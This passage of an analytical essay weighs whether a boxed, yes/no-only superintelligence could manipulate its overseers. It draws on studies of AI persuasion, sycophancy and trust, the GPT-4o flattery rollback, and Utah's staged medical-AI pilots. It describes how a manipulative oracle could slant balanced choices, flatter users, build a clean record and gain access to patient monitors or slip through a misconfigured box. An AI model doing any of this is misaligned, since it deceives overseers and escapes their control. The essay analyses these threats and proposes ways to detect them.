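All three tasks were games for very small sums. The players had no colleagues to consult and, in the game with the squares, knew nothing about which option was better. The chemists in the dementia laboratory would have years of evidence about their compounds, but they ask the machine to choose between A and B because that evidence hasn't settled the matter. That puts them in much the same position as a player choosing between two squares.

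### Advice of one bit

An oracle gives answers instead of rewards. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people a set of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. People then saw an AI's one-word verdict on the same faces and could change their answer. The AI had learned from slightly biased human answers and exaggerated the bias, so it called about 65% of the sets sad when exactly half were.

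When the AI disagreed with them, people changed their answer 33% of the time, compared with 4% for people who saw no advice. More worryingly, the answers people gave before seeing the AI's verdict also shifted, from calling 50.7% of the sets sad in the first block of trials with the AI to 61.4% in the last. The AI's 300 one-bit answers had unintentionally changed people's own judgement. The drift was smaller when the researchers told people that the AI's answers came from another person.

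If this happened in the dementia laboratory, a slight slant in the machine's answers towards drugs that need constant measurements could gradually make such drugs look more promising to the chemists, who might then propose one without asking the machine. However, people who have seen twelve faces for half a second are unusually unsure of themselves, whereas chemists can study their data for as long as they like.

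People have some ability to tell good advice from bad. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants switched to the AI's suggestion 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. However, those suggestions came with explanations, which a yes/no lamp can't provide. People's ability to judge advice would also help them much less when the options are nearly equal.

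### Earning trust and losing it

How much should a good record count? Suppose the overseers start by treating every possible accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If they check n answers and s of them are correct, the probability that the next one is correct is

P = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Four correct answers out of four give an estimate of 5/6, or 83%, and 98 out of 98 give 99%. If the next answer is wrong, the estimate falls only to 99/101, or 98%. The formula assumes that the answers the overseers check are a fair sample of the ones they will rely on, but a manipulative oracle would make sure they aren't.

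Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied how real people respond to such a record. They wrote 30 hard questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. In a trial run, people got only 47% right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never.

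When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and the model that was always wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the always-right model persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong model 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. People evidently couldn't judge the models' reliability from the conversations alone.

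Jones and colleagues found that people tended to rely heavily on the model from the beginning, and relied on it less only when they saw that it was wrong. In a later experiment, people also trusted language models more than human advisers (83% against 65%). In the laboratory story, the machine has to earn trust through a long series of correct answers, but these results suggest that a manipulative oracle might not have to earn much, as long as it kept the trust it started with.

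In one experiment, some participants had no conversation and saw only a line naming one of the two answers as correct, which is very close to a yes/no oracle. Conversation was much more persuasive than this hint. But a record of being right didn't help the conversations significantly more than it helped the hints, which suggests that a reputation works even when the adviser can't explain anything. Participants were no more likely to accept a true hint than a false one.

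The first experiment included a small version of the trap the argument describes. Forty people saw the model argue for the correct answer four times, with confirmation each time. For 24 of them, the model then argued for a false answer. Their confidence moved an estimated 46 points towards it, compared with 45 points for the whole group of 40, so having seen the earlier answers confirmed did not visibly protect them. However, the participants were psychology students with only four earlier answers to go on, and the model could argue in full sentences rather than just answer yes or no.

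A visible error can reduce trust more than the formula suggests. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* cites earlier work in which people reacted particularly strongly to a machine's failures. Its own participants, mostly nurses, judged recommendations on 21 invented cases. Their trust declined over one series of cases but stayed fairly stable over another, so errors don't always reduce trust. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, the researchers lowered a pill-recognition system's accuracy from 98.5% to 79% so that pharmacists would see enough errors. They warned that rare errors might stand out more in a system that is nearly always right.

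If that is true of oracles, it makes Armstrong's random checks more valuable. One exposed lie might lower the overseers' trust in a machine with a long clean record by far more than one point in a hundred. But they would lose trust in an honest machine in the same way after a mistake, and might replace it with a manipulative one that had been more careful about which answers they could check.

When people get little feedback, they fall back on rules of thumb. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes work by Lu and Yin in which such rules led people to rely on an AI either too much or too little. An obvious rule for overseers who can't check an answer is to trust a machine that usually agrees with their opinions, which would reward the machine for flattery.

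### Flattery through a lamp

Language models often flatter their users by agreeing with them. A version of GPT-4o did this so conspicuously in 2025 that OpenAI withdrew it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng and colleagues, compared people who discussed conflicts with a flattering model to people who used a less agreeable one. In live chats, people who used the flattering model rated its ability and reliability 8% higher and its integrity 9% higher. When participants only imagined the conversation, both differences were 6%.

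Over longer periods, flattery can also change where people go for advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. By the end of one three-week study, people were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to the flattering AI as to close friends and family. Given a choice of response styles, most preferred the flattering one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion in their conversations.

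A yes/no oracle can't compliment people, but it can agree with them. If a chemist asks whether it was right to abandon compound C, the machine risks nothing by showing a green light when nobody can check the answer. A green light probably wouldn't make many people feel understood, so these experiments are weak evidence about how much trust it would win. Still, if the machine agreed with the chemist over hundreds of questions, the chemist could come to think it has good judgement.

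Overseers could easily defend against this by sometimes asking the question both ways, with a reset in between. They might ask "Was it right to abandon compound C?" and later "Should we have kept compound C?" If the machine said yes to both, that would show it was saying what it thought the chemist wanted to hear. To avoid being caught, it would have to work out from the wording which answer the chemist really wanted, so a neutral question such as "Is C more promising than D?" would be safer still.

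### Persuasion in whole sentences

A machine can do much more with free text than with yes/no answers. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, the models shifted ratings by 9.4 percentage points relative to people who had no persuasive conversation. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

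GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points more persuasive. The amount of information also mattered a great deal. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the study's conditions, and 75% among models whose developers had done their final training.

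In the most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 claims per conversation, and roughly 30% of them were inaccurate. Yet when the researchers told one model to invent information, it didn't become more persuasive. This suggests that the models persuaded people by making many claims, and that the inaccuracy was a side effect.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested this explanation by limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies. Without those limits, the AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, and its replies averaged 294 words to the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. It then did no better than debaters whom the researchers had coached.

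The restricted AI still moved people by nearly ten points, even though its replies were over 80% shorter. A lamp might be less persuasive because it can't make any claims beyond the answer itself, but we can't safely assume that the trend continues from twelve claims to none. Overseers may also supply the missing arguments in their questions. If they ask whether compound B is better because doctors could adjust the dose every hour, the AI can endorse their own reason with a green light.

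Persuasion faded with time. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. This is reassuring for political opinions, since people can change their minds again before they vote. It would be much less reassuring in the dementia laboratory, which might choose compound B on Tuesday and spend the money for its only trial by the end of the month, so the chemists could not reverse the decision if they later came to doubt it.

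People are also harder to persuade on some subjects than on others. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

In all these studies, the researchers arranged for people to discuss the subject on which the machine was meant to persuade them. For a more natural test, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot that 3,160 people used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some of them had a version that argued against their opinion of a universal basic income whenever the topic could come up without arousing suspicion. This moved support for one such policy by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish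 from chance, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

The hidden persuader had few opportunities. Over the eight weeks, 40% of its users never had a conversation that mentioned a basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. This lack of contact can't fully explain the small effect, because even if the one-point change came entirely from the other 60%, their average change would be less than two points. Those users had only a few such conversations each, and the chatbot had to keep its remarks brief and casual.

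An oracle has even less control over the subject, because it can't mention anything the overseers haven't asked about. This is a strength of the yes/no rule. A machine that wanted to change the chemists' politics through questions about molecules would probably fail. But to get itself connected to the patients' monitors, it only has to wait for a question whose answer leads there. It doesn't have to slip in its opinion, because the overseers have asked for it.

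### What personal information adds

The largest study suggests that information about a person makes a model only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of their models the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some conditions also nine facts such as age, gender and party. On average this added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than one point. If the gain were much larger, it would be especially important to limit what overseers' questions reveal about them.

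Smaller studies have sometimes found larger benefits from personalization. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues reported four studies with 1,788 participants. Messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles had significantly more influence than unmatched messages.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement with its position by 81% compared with a human opponent who didn't have them. Leaving out ties, it was the more persuasive of the two about 64% of the time (1.81 / 2.81 ≈ 0.64). Without the facts, its advantage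 over people was not statistically significant.

The paper originally concluded that GPT-4 was also significantly more persuasive with personal facts than without them, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected this in their *Author Correction*. The recalculated p-value is 0.07 instead of 0.04, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The best estimate is still a 49% increase in the odds, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight decrease to more than a doubling. The study therefore doesn't contradict the much larger one, although it leaves room for a bigger effect in some settings. GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage of these debates. Personal details might matter more when there is little space for evidence, but nobody has shown this.

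Tailoring a message to a wrong guess about someone can make it less persuasive than a general message. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations in two studies. Messages tailored to their recipients beat general ones in only one study, while messages tailored to a different kind of person did worse than general ones in both. A machine that had misread its overseers might therefore do better to use general messages. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that results in this field may conflict because researchers personalise in such different ways.

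Familiarity may matter more than personalisation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a language model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some used a model with access to their earlier conversations or to a summary of their answers to a long survey, while others used a model with no information about them. Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close the model seemed more than personalisation did. An oracle that the laboratory consults every day would get this benefit without learning personal details such as its overseers' ages.

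These results weaken the link between the argument's first claim and its third, at least for a boxed language model, which might gain very little persuasive power from working out that a particular chemist is 45 and votes for the Greens. But the experiments compare a machine that has personal facts with one that has only general knowledge of people. They don't include a machine with no knowledge of people, which is what Drexler and Chalmers wanted to put in the box. The closest evidence for that case is the game with two squares, where an adversary with the wrong model of its opponent lost most of its influence.

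The kind of information also matters. A chemist's age and politics are poor predictors of whether a red light will make that chemist give up or ask again. The adversary in the game with the squares had no such personal facts, but it could follow each player's choices and adjust to them. The overseers' later questions would similarly show an oracle how they respond to its answers, which is more useful than knowing their age or politics.

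### What the lamp can still do

A machine that can't use sentences, facts or praise can still choose between the options its overseers are considering, and it can still have a reputation. The effect of each depends on the other, because a choice matters only as far as people trust the machine enough to follow it.

Suppose the chemists face a series of choices that nobody can check, and the machine always favors the option that leads to wider channels. Left alone, the chemists would pick that option half the time. If they change their minds in a third of the cases where the machine disagrees, as people did with the sad and happy faces, they will pick it about 66% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.33). A plan that needs five such choices to go the machine's way would then succeed about 13% of the time, compared with 3% by chance. If the machine's track record led them to follow it every time, the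 plan would always succeed.

The first figure is more realistic for people who are forming their own opinion and treat the machine as one adviser among several. But a laboratory that has built a superintelligence to answer questions it can't answer itself will probably follow the machine's advice much more often than one time in three, because otherwise it would be wasting its money.

The laboratory could measure this influence by copying the design of the experiment with the faces. The chemists would write down their choice before looking at the lamp, then record any change they made afterwards. If changes were equally likely to go either way, the probability that at least 20 out of 25 would favour drugs that needed constant monitoring would be about 0.2%. An honest oracle might produce the same pattern if those drugs really were better, but the chemists would still know which way the machine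 was moving them before anyone proposed connecting it to the monitors.

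## What deployed systems and real incidents show

Nobody has held a superintelligence in a box and limited it to yes/no answers, so there is no record of how overseers behave with one. The closest cases come from a search engine, a chatbot, a state's trial of medical AI and the software agents people now use at home. None shows a system planning to win trust through one-word answers. But they involve customers, patients and people with real illnesses, who had more to lose than the volunteers in most experiments.

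### The searches AOL released

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million web searches by more than 650,000 of its users for researchers to study. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data*, estimated that this was about a third of one per cent of the company's data for the three months covered. AOL had replaced each user's name with a number. It withdrew the file within days, but people had already copied it.

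A search log is much like a list of an overseer's questions. People search to get answers, and they seldom think they are describing their own lives. *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006), a New York Times article, describes a user who had made hundreds of searches, including "numb fingers", "60 single men" and "dog that urinates on everything". These suggest an illness, a wish for company and a difficult pet.

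She had also searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in a particular subdivision, and several people with the surname Arnold. *NYT Finds An AOL Searcher* (Battelle, 2006) quotes the part of the article in which these clues lead to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn with three dogs. When a reporter read some of the searches to her, she said they were hers.

A few clues of this kind are enough to find somebody. If the name of a town narrows 300 million Americans down to 10,000, it gives about 15 bits. A surname that one person in 1,000 shares gives another ten bits, which leaves about ten people.

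This is good evidence for the argument's first claim, that questions carry information about the people who ask them. It also supports Armstrong's warning that people can't tell how much they are giving away, since AOL had assigned the numbers to protect its users' anonymity. A careful laboratory would keep names and places out of its questions, but it would find it much harder to leave out everything else its staff need to mention to get a useful answer.

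The numbers also made the identification possible, because they linked searches by the same person. Anyone could have searched for "numb fingers." If AOL had given every search a new number, the reporters would have had 20 million unconnected searches, with nothing to link the ones for people named Arnold to the one for landscapers. Lampson's advice to make a confined program memoryless would similarly make it harder for an oracle to connect the questions it is asked.

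Searches can mislead a reader too. Arnold often looked up her friends' ailments, so somebody who took every search as a fact about her would have wrongly concluded that she had those illnesses. The dementia laboratory's machine would have the same difficulty if a chemist asked about strokes fifty times, because the chemist might be afraid of having one or might just be doing the job. The reporters could check their conclusion by talking to Arnold, but a boxed machine would have to wait for a later question to correct its mistake.

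The people who read these searches already knew what a surname is and why somebody might want a landscaper, so we can't tell from this case what a machine without human data could have inferred from the same searches.

### A flattering update

Arnold revealed herself through the content of her questions. People can also teach a machine about themselves with single clicks, as they did before OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o in April 2025. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and began rolling it back the following Monday.

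OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, and combines several reward signals to score their responses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward signal based on users' clicks on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Like a boxed AI's yes/no answer, a click carries at most one bit, but it goes from people to the machine.

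Training can pick up a preference so slight that users may not know they have it. Suppose users see equal numbers of agreeable and blunt responses, and give a thumbs up to 52% of the agreeable ones and 48% of the blunt ones. Each click then carries only about a thousandth of a bit about which kind of response the user had read. But after 10,000 clicks on each kind, the gap would be more than five times the standard error, too large to put down to chance. At 20 questions a day, the dementia laboratory would need almost three years to supply that many answers, so this way of learning about people is more dangerous in a mass product than in a small box.

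In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback, but it was later more cautious about how much the clicks had contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's preliminary assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that user feedback had probably made the problem worse. The company didn't publish an experiment that separates the effect of the clicks from the rest.

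Under this explanation, the model could become more agreeable without planning anything, because users tended to approve of agreement and the training rewarded whatever they approved of. This supports the argument's second claim in a weak form, because many tiny signals can fit a machine to people's desires without the machine reasoning about them. (GPT-4o had also learned about people from their writing, so the training on clicks didn't have to start from nothing.) The case supports part of the third claim more directly, since the training produced answers that people accepted for reasons other than their quality.

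Before OpenAI released the update, the new model did well on the company's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' reactions. It later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI took the users' approval as evidence of quality, but that approval may have come partly from the flattery, in which case the flaw helped get the model released.

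Overseers who judge an oracle by how satisfied they are with its answers could make the same mistake. Flattery could make this more likely, since it raised people's trust in a model in laboratory experiments. However, OpenAI didn't report that users gave the flattering model more power or followed more of its advice, and the company noticed the problem within days. Flattery is fairly easy to recognize in whole sentences, because anyone can read an absurd compliment and complain. It would be harder to recognize in an oracle that agreed with its overseers too often, because they would see only a list of approvals.

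After the episode, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements looked good, and to give more weight to testers who use the model directly. The second promise would be of limited use to the dementia laboratory. Testers can sense that a paragraph is wrong without being able to explain why, but they would have very little to go on when the whole answer is a red lamp.

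### Utah's staged oversight

OpenAI went from a small trial to a full release in one step, whereas Utah has written a more gradual policy into its agreements with medical AI companies. In October 2026, the New York company Nolla Health announced a one-year pilot in which an AI can prescribe acne treatments to adults in Utah without an office visit. Patients complete a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the company states that the system can select only from treatments approved in advance. This restriction makes the system resemble the low-bandwidth oracle, which chooses from a short list of safe answers.

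ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports three stages, as described by the company. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently review and approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. After that, a doctor reviews a tenth of the prescriptions each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has passed to a person. (ASCO AI in Oncology describes the final sample as weekly, but the state's account also describes it as monthly.) To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

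This turns the argument's fourth claim, that overseers give a trusted system more power, into official policy. The pilot had just begun in October, so it is evidence of what careful officials intend to do, but not yet of what they do once they have the figures.

The case for their plan is strong, because having a doctor approve every prescription forever would remove much of the benefit, and removing the doctor on the first day would put patients at risk. Loosening review in stages lets officials find most ordinary faults while a person can still catch them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes pilots as advancing "on evidence, not on schedule", so a company that misses a target stays at its current stage. A severe adverse event brings back full review by doctors. The office is also less willing to test a system when a wrong answer would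 do more harm or be harder to undo, so acne cream is a sensible place to start.

The agreements also contain a sensible rule about uncertainty. When a case goes beyond what the AI may handle, the AI has to stop and pass it to a person, and the office wrote the agreements so that a company gains nothing by passing on fewer cases. Under the same rule, the machine in the dementia laboratory would not be penalized for showing an amber light. It would have one less reason to guess, but it could also more easily discourage a line of research by showing a long run of amber lights.

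Overseers don't have to trust an AI more as time passes, and Utah has sometimes tightened its restrictions. In an earlier pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. At first, the whole pilot could move to its second phase after 250 prescriptions. The state later required 250 for each group of medications and removed two drugs from the list. A second company, Legion Health, faces stricter targets for psychiatric drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires its AI to agree with doctors on more than 98% of its first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000.

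### What a good record can hide

A manipulative system would also try to build a good record. Suppose officials think a new system has a 60% chance of being honest and competent, a 39% chance of being incompetent and a 1% chance of being manipulative. Honest, competent systems and manipulative ones both pass the first stage 95% of the time, while incompetent ones pass 5% of the time. After the system passes, the chance that it is incompetent falls from 39% to about 3%, but the chance that it is manipulative rises from 1% to about 1.6%, because the test has removed most of the incompetent candidates.

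The test was well worth running, and in this example it left officials with a system that is honest and competent about 95% of the time. There is no sign that Nolla's AI, or any other in these pilots, is manipulative. For an AI that picks acne creams, incompetence is a much more realistic worry, and staging deals with it well. The same procedure would be much less reassuring for the kind of system the boxing argument is about, a superintelligence that understood how it was being tested.

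The main measure in these pilots is agreement with doctors, which does not detect a bias between equally good options. Suppose two creams suit a patient equally well, and a system always chooses the one that requires more follow-up scans. A doctor who reviews the prescription will approve it because it is a good one. The system could do this in every balanced case and still have 100% agreement. The dementia laboratory's machine likewise slants its answer when compounds A and B look equally promising.

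Doctors could expose such a slant in the same way as the chemists, by writing down their own choice before seeing the system's.

A good safety record also applies only to the conditions in which it was collected. About three months after Doctronic's system went live, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Yet according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an outside team found potential weaknesses when it deliberately attacked the system. The office judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Both findings can be true because ordinary patients don't ask the questions an attacker would.

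Even in ordinary use, 500 patients is a small number. If none of them suffers a serious adverse event, officials can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.6%. That may be acceptable for one product in one state, but among a million patients it could still mean thousands of injuries. The monthly samples would help find persistent faults. If a system made five obvious mistakes a month, a 10% sample would have about a 41% chance of catching at least one in any given month, and about a 96% chance over six months.

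In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending Doctronic's pilot immediately, for reasons unrelated to manipulation. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use, and they argued that every renewal requires a fresh judgement about doses, side effects and other drugs. State officials refused to suspend the pilot in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a doctor was still reviewing every decision. They said the AI would have to show consistent safety before that changed.

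Their answer was reasonable, but it relied on a safeguard that the plan was designed to remove. The same problem could arise in any programme that lifts restrictions in stages. At each stage, officials can justify continuing by pointing to the restrictions still in place, and continuing produces the record they need to lift those restrictions. To prevent this, an overseer would have to ask at the beginning whether evidence from the earlier stages could ever justify the final one.

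In the same reply, the state cited as a safeguard that Doctronic's AI couldn't start new prescriptions. Six months later, Utah let Nolla's AI start them. Nolla's is a different system with a much shorter list of drugs, and the state doesn't attribute the decision to Doctronic's record. The office says renewals came first because the task was narrow. Still, each approval makes the next one look like a smaller step. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that the newest pilots could eventually provide medication without human review.

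Officials also have good reasons to want these systems to succeed. Utah estimates that up to 500,000 people in the state lack adequate access to mental health care. In the first months of Doctronic's pilot, the office had reports of conveniences, such as service at any hour and in several languages, but not yet robust evidence of benefits. A machine could benefit from this pressure to succeed without having to create it. Staff at the dementia laboratory would feel the pressure more strongly, because patients would forget more with every month of caution.

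### Agents with email and a credit card

Most people who use AI don't give it access in stages. By late 2026, consumer agents could send email and make purchases for their users. People who connect an agent to their accounts have given it more access than the dementia laboratory's machine gains by the end of the story. The agent can read its user's email, so it doesn't have to infer much from questions, and it can act without needing a person to carry out its advice.

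This supports the fourth claim only in part. People evidently give wide access to machines they find useful, often without anything like Utah's 500 reviewed cases. But they believe these products are reasonably safe. Somebody who lets an agent buy groceries might still refuse to connect a machine that its own designers had locked up as dangerous. The agents also had these channels from the start, so they are poor evidence that a machine limited to one lamp could earn an internet connection.

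Developers can fail to isolate a system even when they intend to. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had reached real outside systems during tests because of misconfigured isolation. Armstrong's case for boxes assumed that a well-designed box would leave social engineering as the only way out. A machine in a badly configured box may be able to escape without persuading anyone, even if its answers are limited to yes and no.

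The forum member who doubted that anyone would bother to box an AI was right about consumer products. A laboratory that believed its machine was dangerous might still limit its output to a lamp with three colours. But the chemists working with it would probably use agents at home to answer their email, so they would know how much more the boxed machine could do for them with fewer restrictions.
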